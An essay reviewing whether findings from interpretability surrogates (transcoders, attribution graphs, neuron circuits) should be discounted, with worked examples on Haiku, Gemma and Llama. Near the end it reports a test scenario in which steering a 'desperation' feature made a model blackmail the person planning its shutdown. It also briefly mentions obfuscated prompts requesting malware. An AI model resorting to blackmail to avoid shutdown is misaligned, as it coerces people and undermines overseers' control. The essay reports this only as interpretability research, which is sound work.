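Most of the inputs in the training data are zero and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds the network's own solution almost exactly. Olah then makes one particular input turn up again and again, in the main example 5% of the time:

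p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …]

Now the transcoder learns an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On the repeated input, p · x is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and correctly outputs p. If only one or two of the first three numbers are positive, p · x is at most 2 and the feature stays off. The transcoder has memorized p, though the network it imitates processes p like any other input.

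The sparsity penalty favors memorizing p. The network's own solution needs three active features for p, one for each number. The memorized solution reconstructs p just as well with one, so its penalty is lower. Olah's transcoder also rotated its three ordinary features so that they no longer activate on p. When he varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether memorization features appeared. Real networks very likely memorize some of their training data too, and a memorization feature would be accurate in those cases. So someone who finds one in a surrogate can't tell from the surrogate alone whether the network memorized the text or only the transcoder did.

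The outputs for p don't reveal the difference, but the derivatives do. In the original network, a small increase in the first number changes only the first output. With the memorized feature, it changes all three outputs equally, so an attribution graph would give three causes for each output where the network has one. The table of all these derivatives is called the Jacobian. Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

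‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Computing this in full would take a great deal of computation, so he estimates it by multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors and comparing the results. In the toy network this removed the memorized feature, although the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated. A transcoder can also achieve a misleading match by learning features that have large weights but are barely active, since these change the derivatives with almost no loss of sparsity. A good transcoder should not match the network's Jacobian perfectly, because it should leave out effects that are by-products of superposition. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, for example, its Jacobian contains many small effects of this kind.

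*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a later overview, lists Olah's worry among the limitations of transcoders and Jacobian matching as one proposed solution. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the match in a real model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. At layer 22, the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The memorized feature above would score 1/√3, or about 0.58, against the true Jacobian if it were the only feature active on p. Because of superposition, a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that 70% of the mechanism is wrong, and it is unclear what a faithful transcoder would score. Still, such a low score makes it hard to presume that the mechanisms agree.

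Olah asks readers to treat the note like a few minutes of preliminary results at a lab meeting. He also argues that transcoders can't stray too far from the network they imitate, because each one has to match the network's real activations after a single nonlinear step. This is like requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every operation. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained because they can skip an intermediate step, as one did with a small hand-built Boolean network.

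A language model with known parts offers a more realistic test. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active at a time. The MLP's output is then a sum of 8 known vectors, the kind of structure transcoders are meant to find. They gave a transcoder exactly the right number of features and the right sparsity. Its normalized error was 0.01, far below the errors reported for Haiku or 18L, yet the average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest learned one was only 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE scored 0.465. Part of the gap between low error and low similarity may come from neurons that are seldom active, since they hardly affect the reconstruction error but count as much as any others in the average similarity. Those neurons could still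 matter to someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

### What the surrogate fails to rebuild

An attribution graph can also omit the part of the computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues call the part that isn't reconstructed "dark matter". They used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Haiku for malware, and it refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. They don't find this surprising, because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text, but attackers choose unusual prompts on purpose.

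Their graphs also show only active features by default. In Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features, and explaining a made-up answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were off. A missing part does limited harm to a claim that some mechanism exists, because the mechanism can be real even if the account of it is incomplete. It does more harm to a claim that the network has no mechanism for, say, deception, because that mechanism could be in the part that the surrogate failed to rebuild. Many safety claims are of this second kind, and the case for a default discount is strongest for them.

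### Earlier versions of the argument

The dispute is older than transcoders. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objected to training a second, simpler model to explain a black box whose predictions affect people's lives. She argued that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a completely faithful one would equal the original model, which would then be unnecessary. In her view, if the explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

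Rudin's better argument is that a surrogate can match the original model's predictions almost perfectly and still use different features. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of the same dependence. Rudin answers that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. If the effect of age is curved, a linear model can't fit it fully and may attribute the remainder to race. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

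The COMPAS case also undermines Rudin's 90% argument. A surrogate could match every score and be wrong about the reason every time, so its rate of agreement on predictions doesn't measure how many of its explanations are correct. It would therefore be a mistake to turn a replacement model's 50% top-1 agreement into a 50% discount. An explanation can also leave out detail without being false. Rudin was writing about surrogates that have to match only the final prediction, while transcoders have to match the network at every layer, so her argument applies to them with less force.

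Her own solution was to avoid the problem by using interpretable models from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this as a rule that deployers should not use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. It adds that companies and agencies following this rule would rarely, if ever, use black boxes for such decisions. The advice doesn't yet help much in practice with large language models, because nobody has an interpretable model that can do the same work. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer is a step in that direction, but it has only five layers and writes children's stories.

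Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested surrogates on data unlike the data used to fit them. They trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the attention step, for instance by compressing the vectors that determine where the network attends. With these vectors reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the network generalized.

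With another simplification, the error was in the opposite direction. When the researchers made the network attend only to the highest-scoring position, the simplified version did slightly better than the original on brackets nested deeper than in training. As with the addition graph, a rater can't assume that all the errors are in the same direction.

In larger models trained on Java code, simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. Agreement was lowest when the models had to copy names from earlier in the text, where simplifying a single attention head cut it to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Friedman and colleagues suggest that some features matter for generalization but account for little of the variation in the activations, so a method that keeps the largest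 variation drops them. They studied compression and clustering in small models, one component at a time, and did not test transcoders. Two years later Olah raised the same concern about transcoders, that a different mechanism may generalize differently, but his toy example doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### Whether a default discount is fair

All science works through models, so one could object that a rule against them would discount most of what biologists know. Šekrst and Geld compare using a replacement model to study a commercial language model with using a laboratory organism to study the animal it represents. They intend the comparison as a warning, because researchers in both fields rely on a similarity they seldom test. Neuroscience has had a similar problem. For years researchers studied the retina with simple bars and grids. Friedman and colleagues recount that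 only the use of natural scenes led to the discovery of cells that respond when an object moves differently from its background. The earlier work was still worth doing, but its conclusions applied less widely than they seemed to.

Méloux and colleagues consider the more radical answer that an explanation needn't be the only true one if it predicts and controls behaviour. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. This defence works for a surrogate only as long as its predictions match the original model's. The bracket models show how the two can diverge on new inputs, where a safety claim most depends on their agreement.

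The more serious complaint is that a default discount is the same for good and bad surrogates. The best transcoder for 18L had about half the reconstruction error of the best one for Haiku, yet under a flat deduction, findings from both would drop one level. A flat deduction is also harsher than GRADE, where a mismatch alone doesn't lower the rating.

A defender can answer that the discount is only a starting point. GRADE initially rates observational studies as low-certainty evidence, but the large colonoscopy study still counted as high-certainty evidence. Findings from a good surrogate can be upgraded in the same way once someone has shown that the surrogate is good. Until then, they are discounted because other surrogates are faulty, which seems acceptable when the claim is that a network is safe and the people making the claim are usually the ones able to run the tests.

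A starting discount is justified for findings about mechanisms, but not for every finding. The toy network gives a reason to expect a surrogate's mechanisms to differ from the original's, and the measurements on Gemma and the sparse transformer suggest that such differences are common. The case for a discount is much weaker when the finding is that certain information is present in the activations, which on Olah's account an SAE can show without misleading anyone. Olah also separates unfaithfulness from a lack of simplicity, which he regards more as making a model harder to understand. Haiku's lookup table for addition may be partly an example of the latter, and if so it deserves a smaller discount than a memorized shortcut would.

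### Grounds for lifting the discount

None of these researchers lists conditions for restoring full confidence, but their arguments imply several. The best known is testing the finding by intervening on the original network, although Šekrst and Geld think this reduces the problem without removing it, because the features researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder. Olah's argument implies that the surrogate's Jacobian should match the network's over many inputs, apart from the small effects of superposition. Friedman and colleagues' work suggests checking the match on inputs unlike those used to fit the surrogate. One could also require that the same training method recover the known parts of a test model much more closely than 0.709, and that error nodes account for little of the influence in the graph.

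A direct test of whether two models work in the same way would be better still. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share a mechanistic interpretation without interpreting either, and demonstrates it on toy models and pre-trained language models. If the algorithm proved reliable for comparing a network with its replacement model, finding that they share an interpretation would be a strong reason to drop the discount for the behaviour tested. The surrogate would still lack whatever it failed to reconstruct, so a claim that some mechanism is absent would need separate evidence about the error nodes.

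## The view that tests on the original network remove the discount

The case for a default discount depends on the evidence coming from the surrogate. But researchers can use a surrogate only to suggest a hypothesis, then test it on the original network. On this view, if they intervene on the original network and it responds as the hypothesis predicts, the evidence for the hypothesis is direct and needs no discount.

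People who build attribution graphs describe them in much this way. Ameisen and colleagues write that graphs provide hypotheses that researchers must validate by perturbing the network. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) say they cannot be certain of conclusions about Haiku drawn from graphs that describe a replacement model. When an intervention has the predicted effect, they "gain confidence" that the graph captures a real, though possibly incomplete, mechanism. This is more cautious than the view that a successful test removes the discount.

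A good argument for the stronger view is that where a hypothesis came from has no bearing on whether it is justified. A chemist may pick a drug because a computer model of a protein suggested it, but raters don't mark down the later trial for that, because the trial tested the drug on real patients. Šekrst and Geld, writing about a different interpretability tool, make the same point with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it.

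### How an intervention works

Researchers can't switch off a transcoder feature in Haiku, because Haiku doesn't contain one. They can change Haiku's activations by the amount that the feature contributes in the surrogate. Suppose a feature has activation a and writes the vector d(ℓ) to layer ℓ. To multiply its activation by M, they replace the MLP output y(ℓ) with

y(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a · d(ℓ)

Setting M to 0 removes the contribution (ablation), and setting M to −1 reverses it. Researchers can also add the vector of an inactive feature, and they call most changes of this kind steering. The surrogate supplies the direction, and the network's own later layers produce the response.

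Features in a cross-layer transcoder write to many layers, so a test that changes one can count its effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already alter what the network writes at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by fixing the MLP outputs over a range of layers at precomputed values, so the MLPs can respond to the change only after that range. They also keep attention patterns as they were in the normal run, so their tests don't show how the network would respond if its attention could change.

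### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph, Dallas features activate Texas features. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which combine with the Texas features to activate "say Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

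If the graph is right about the Texas step, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. The researchers found features for California by tracing the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then made these changes in Haiku:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit the Dallas features | Texas and "say Austin" features weaken, "say a capital" features hardly change, and Haiku names other state capitals |
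| Inhibit the "capital" features | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" features weaken, and Texas features hardly change |
| Inhibit the "say a capital" features | Haiku gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Inhibit the Texas features and activate the California ones | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring any of these effects, so they couldn't redraw the groups to fit the results.

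The California swap confirms the fairly narrow claim that, on this prompt, Haiku's later layers can use activity along these directions to select which state's capital to name. If Haiku had only a memorized link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state should not have produced Sacramento. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a surrogate that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that do not appear in the original.

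The test doesn't show how much of the normal answer depends on the Texas step. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and the shortcut exist side by side, and a strong enough swap could override the shortcut however much the shortcut usually contributes. The test also doesn't show how Haiku stores state capitals. The joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues calls such graphs "execution traces" because each follows a single prompt. It also describes a graph for Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, with a similar Texas step and similar shortcuts. This makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of Haiku's transcoder, although the second graph is still evidence from a surrogate.

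### How well graphs predict the effects of ablation

The Dallas prompt is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so success on this prompt is a poor guide to how an untested graph would do. Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader check on 20 prompts, ablating every feature in each graph and recording how the activations of later features changed in the original network. Each intervention ran from the layer where the feature reads its input to two layers later.

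They divided each change by the later feature's original activation and took the absolute value, because the graph's influence scores have no sign. The average Spearman correlation between these values and the influence scores was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and it is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

If influence in the graph and measured effect follow a bivariate normal distribution after suitable rescaling, a correlation of 0.72 means that, of two randomly chosen pairs of features, the pair with the higher influence also has the larger effect about three times in four. Guessing would be right half the time. The graph is a useful guide to what will happen, but it is wrong too often for anyone to treat an untested edge as established. The correlation also doesn't show whether the graph has the sign or size of an effect right.

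Some of the agreement may be automatic. Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes some word more likely. With attention fixed, inhibiting A will almost inevitably weaken B, because the edge between them is a product of the same vectors that the researchers use to intervene and to measure. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct edges are "nearly forced" to pass, and that the real test is whether C and the word respond. This is why Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the network's output as their most important evidence. In the Dallas case, the answer "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than the drop in the Texas features.

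*DifFRACT* reports a similar measurement in the original image generator, with single-layer transcoders. For each of 86 graphs, the researchers ablated each of the 30 most influential features and measured its effect on the others. The mean Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.68 for graphs explaining a feature in the image half of the network and 0.55 for those explaining one in the text half. Individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, so a good average doesn't guarantee that any particular graph is accurate. The predictions were most accurate for the strongest influences. Among weak and moderate influences, feature pairs with similar predicted strengths could differ tenfold or more in their actual effects.

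Der and colleagues also found substantial agreement between edges and interventions across 300 conversations, but they checked only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph. Together, these results support testing the edges that a safety argument relies on, especially the weak ones.

### How coarse the tests are

In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues tested much less than what the graphs predict. They usually perturbed several features at once, tried different layers and kept the one with the largest effect, and checked only whether other features and the output moved in the expected direction.

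Their addition example shows what such a check can miss. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in "36+59=", Haiku answered 98, and they noticed that 8 is the last digit of 9+9. If the network had simply added the remaining digit to itself, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Both results count as successes if the prediction is only that the last digit will change.

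The researchers also strengthened their interventions, pushing features to negative multiples of their normal activation because ablation was often too weak to change the answer. In one prompt about an acronym, inhibiting a feature that promotes the letter A had little effect at a factor of −1 and a visible one at −5. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that each feature captures only part of a mechanism, so interventions have to overcompensate for the rest. That is plausible, because the group inhibited in this example contained one feature and others contained six. But a feature that plays only a minor part in a normal run would also need a strong intervention to have a visible effect.

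A GRADE rater would probably classify choosing the best layer or strength as risk of bias rather than indirectness, because a trial that reports whichever follow-up date looked best may still have enrolled exactly the right patients. Similarly, intervening on the original network can remove the reason to rate down for indirectness but introduce another. The 0.72 measurement is less open to this complaint because the researchers ablated every feature, without amplification and over a fixed range of layers.

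### Steering that bypasses the normal route

A direction can also control a network's output without being what normally causes it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units. With simple weights, the example works as follows. Units h₁ and h₃ copy the input, h₂ is always 0, and

output = 2h₂ + h₃

On a normal run only h₃ matters. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ never varies.

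Suppose the input is 1, so the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Researchers run the network again with an input of 3, which gives (3, 0, 3). They then replace the first run's component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ with the second run's. The two runs differ by (2, 0, 2), whose component along this direction is (1, 1, 0). The units become (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The intervention has exactly the predicted effect, but it works through h₂, which the network never uses.

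The paper proposes removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and repeating the test. In this example, only h₂ remains, and it is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. If the effect remains about as large, the direction is less likely to be this kind of illusion.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found a related problem in language models. They compared learned directions with copying the network's whole state from one run into another at the same place, which involves no learning. The part of the state along a learned direction often changed the output more than the whole state did. In one published study of sentiment, a single direction scored 109.8% on a scale where the whole state scored 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have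 a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposite effect, and training that rewards a large effect selects such parts. Some learned directions had an effect even where copying the whole state had no significant one.

Training doesn't reward transcoder features for changing the output in this way, so the result doesn't apply directly to them. But researchers who try several layers and strengths and keep what works are also selecting for a large effect. They could make the same comparison for Dallas by copying Haiku's whole state from the Oakland prompt at the same tokens and layers, and checking whether the California features have a larger effect on the output than the copied state does.

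The memorized feature in Olah's toy network would pass some interventions too. On the repeated input, the network does output p, so subtracting p from its output would affect later layers just as the surrogate predicts. The feature would fail only if researchers changed one of the input numbers, because the surrogate and the network respond differently to that change. Steering a feature shows how its direction affects later layers. To learn how the network produces that direction, researchers have to change something upstream. In the Dallas case, replacing Texas with California tests what follows the Texas step, and inhibiting Dallas tests what comes before it.

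*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes a control handle from an internal causal variable. Large interventions make the two harder to tell apart because they can push a network into states it never normally reaches. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), steering with a feature for the health effects of coffee worked well at a strength of 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the model's output at 8.

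Defenders can reply that some effects are too specific to come from an intervention that simply overwhelms the network. Haiku wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", and the graph suggested that it had chosen candidate words at the line break, before starting that line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at different tokens, the change affected the final word only at the line break. A vector that simply overwhelmed the network would probably have affected the word from other tokens too. The Dallas results are also specific, since inhibiting the features for the city left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged. These results don't rule out that the interventions worked through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use, but they make that less likely than a single successful intervention would.

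### One confirmed path and the rest of the graph

The Dallas tests bear on a few paths in an attribution graph, which often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning. They don't show whether the other edges are real or whether the graph has missed something. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the responses of the whole local replacement model with those of the original, agreement declined over successive layers, so success near an intervention is weak evidence about distant parts of the graph. GRADE users rate each outcome separately, and it would help to do the same here, so that the rating for "Haiku can use a Texas step on this prompt" isn't applied to the rest of the graph.

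A failed test can also mislead. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of AI assistants' personas, reports that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to, because other features can sustain the same behaviour. The researchers instead steered in both directions. Because steering takes the network outside its normal range, they drew conclusions only from the direction and consistency of the effects. One unsuccessful ablation therefore doesn't disprove an edge, and no single intervention can establish that a mechanism is absent.

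### Predicting which features will steer

If steering success were mostly luck or force, the connections inside a surrogate shouldn't help predict which features will steer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). In their first example, a question about the colour of grass, two features of a cross-layer transcoder are active on the word "green" and promote similar words. Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other does nothing.

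The effective feature leads to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other leads to features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use, so the researchers also tested it on a prompt asking for the code for green. Inhibiting it changed the answer to the code for blue, which showed that it had a causal role on this prompt, though not on the first.

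The researchers ranked each feature's connections by a score called TWERA. For a connection from feature i to feature j it is

TWERA = (average of aᵢ × aⱼ ÷ average of aⱼ) × V

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations and V is the fixed weight between the two features. The score favours connections between features that are active together, which filters out many that exist on paper but never affect the network.

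They then collected 10 groups of three to five similar features, and in each group only one feature steered the answer. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, ranked the features in each group using different kinds of information. A score of 0 means it always ranked the feature that steered the answer first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank score |
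|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the promoted words did, which is some evidence that the surrogate captures causal structure in the original network. But the evidence is weak. There were only 10 groups, the best score is closer to chance than to perfect, and the researchers describe the work as preliminary. They also used steering to decide which feature was correct, so the test can't distinguish a feature that normally causes the behavior from one that is just effective for steering it.

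Their safety example has the same difficulty. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. Haiku 4.5 generally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, and only that one made the model blackmail when the researchers turned it up. This is direct evidence that the feature's direction can produce blackmail in Haiku 4.5. To show that it causes blackmail on a normal run, researchers would need to find a case where the model blackmails someone without steering and show that inhibiting the feature stops it.

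## The view that researchers should study the network's own neurons instead

When researchers steer a transcoder feature, they intervene on the original network, but the transcoder supplies the direction. They could avoid relying on the transcoder by studying the neurons in the network's own MLPs. Neurons exist without a surrogate, so there is no reconstruction error, and switching one off removes a real part of the network. A rater who borrowed GRADE's logic would seem to have no reason to discount this evidence for indirectness.

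Most researchers moved away from studying neurons because so many looked polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of the field, still describes them as polysemantic. Other work from the same year suggests researchers gave up on neurons too early.

### Circuits traced in neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAE features as the building blocks of circuits, which are small sets of parts that together account for some behaviour. The researchers studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the circuit and 40 others to test it.

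Their measure m is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they set every part outside it to its average activation and ran the original network:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything averaged) ÷ (m of the full network − m with everything averaged)

A perfect circuit scores 1. They also averaged the circuit and left everything else intact. They call that score completeness, and it should be 0, because the rest of the network shouldn't be able to do the job alone. (For Ameisen and colleagues' completeness score, higher is better.)

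Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and a circuit of about 200 came close to perfect on both scores. SAE features did no better with circuits of the same size. Earlier comparisons had been less kind to neurons, and Arora and colleagues give two reasons. Researchers had often used the MLP's output as the baseline, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller. The other reason is the method for scoring how much each neuron matters. Arora and colleagues use one called RelP, which freezes the attention patterns, the normalization factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity, and then computes

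importance of v = (v on this sentence − v on its counterpart) × ∂m/∂v

The counterpart is the same sentence with the subject changed from plural to singular, or singular to plural. The frozen network is itself a replacement model, and Arora and colleagues call it one. They use it to choose neurons and then test them in the original network, much as Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to choose interventions.

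They also repeated the Dallas example in the chat version of the same model. Tracing returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that match those in Haiku's graph, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the Texas group produced capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

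This makes it less likely that the Texas step in Haiku's graph came from the transcoder, because the method used no transcoder. However, the researchers knew which groups they were looking for when they picked 23 neurons out of 257, and they chose a separate steering strength for each group. The labels are also imprecise. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron is described as a neuron for words ending in "un". A GRADE rater would probably see a risk of bias here, even though the neurons are real parts of the model.

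### Transcoder features that match single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders add to the neurons that a network already has. The models they studied use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input x:

a_i = σ(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

Here σ is a smooth version of ReLU. Because the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, they count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. At high activations, the positive unit responds mainly to the direction w_up + w_gate and the negative one to w_up − w_gate. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors each match the corresponding vector of a single neuron with a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7.

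They looked for neuron features in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These features are usually a small part of the dictionary, but they are active far more often than the rest. In the second half of the layers, they made up between 14% and 59% of active features, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. At a single layer two-thirds of the way through, with the looser threshold, the range was 38% to 83%. Neuron features therefore account for about half of late-layer activity in a typical transcoder, but not in every one. In attribution graphs, they made up roughly 40% or more of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers and at most 33% in the first third.

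Much of an attribution graph may therefore describe real neurons under other names. Someone rating the evidence could check each important feature against the network's neurons and treat those that match as more direct evidence than those that don't.

The features that don't match a neuron did badly in two tests. In the first, the researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with different random starting values, and counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had learned nearly the same one. In transcoders with 32,000 features, about 9,800 were stable, 7,600 of them neuron features. In transcoders with a million features, only 22,000 were stable, 10,500 of them neuron features. Most of a wide transcoder's features thus seem to depend on where training started, and in these runs many of the non-neuron features had hardly moved from their random starting values.

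These transcoders kept the k largest features for each token. The result doesn't carry over to transcoders that use JumpReLU, such as the one for Haiku. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 that recurred across training runs and 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 of the recurring features didn't match any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski state among their main findings that only neuron features recur, but the JumpReLU result, which is in their appendix, shows that this isn't true in general. They don't explain what the other recurring features are.

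The second test used the Jacobian, the table of local derivatives. In the transcoder whose Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's, the neuron features alone reached 0.3, while the other features reached about 0.05. In late layers of the Gemma models, the strongest neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoders, and the researchers calculated that no approximation with so few active units could do much better than the neurons. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't seem to explain a score as low as 0.3.

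The Jacobian test favours neurons to some extent. An MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, so a feature that copies a strong neuron copies that neuron's term, including any by-products of superposition. Olah argued that a good transcoder should leave those by-products out. Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured only local derivatives and did not compare how the transcoder and the MLP respond to larger interventions.

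Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and switching these off lowered accuracy from about 94% to 24%. In a transcoder for that layer, the researchers found 87 features that write to the same small subspace, 63 of which closely matched neurons. Removing the contributions of those 63 lowered accuracy to 75%. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard them as artifacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 31%, so the 24 apparently matter once the others are gone. This suggests that even features without a matching neuron can carry part of the real computation.

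### Better predictions with worse reconstruction

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons were worse than transcoders at both reconstruction and replacement. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result when they kept only the strongest few dozen neurons for each token and layer and set the others to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above 1, meaning the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average output every time.

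They then trained a linear correction W for each layer, which multiplies the output of the pruned MLP:

ŷ = W · y_pruned

With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, while the FVU stayed well above theirs. The pattern held across the models they tested. Adding more trained terms improved the FVU but not the KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the network's predictions.

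This is good evidence that a few dozen neurons per layer carry most of the information the next layers use. It is weaker evidence that neurons are better than transcoders, because the researchers trained W partly to lower the KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. When Lindsey and colleagues gave their GPT-2 transcoders extra training on the network's final output, the KL divergence fell too. A fair comparison would give both methods the same extra training.

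### How many jobs a neuron has

A circuit of 200 neurons is of little use if nobody can tell what each neuron does. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that most neurons can be understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the older view that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

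In this account, a neuron that seems to respond to a mixture of things has usually expanded from detecting one thing to detecting related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether that counts as one function or two is partly a matter of taste. Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on what one counts as a single thing and on how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations, and asks readers to treat it as a rough indication.

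Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, look at what a neuron adds to the network's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That figure only covers concepts contributed at the same time, so a neuron could still serve one purpose in one text and an unrelated purpose in another. Someone who saw the "John" neuron activate would need the context to know whether it related to hacking or the Bible.

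For safety work, whether a neuron's description predicts what it will do matters more than how many jobs it has. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper. Given only a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is rarely related to a given neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, and only for strong activations. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

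The results may not hold for older designs. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in the early image classifier AlexNet, explanations built from neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those built from principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

### Pruning, linearizing and correcting

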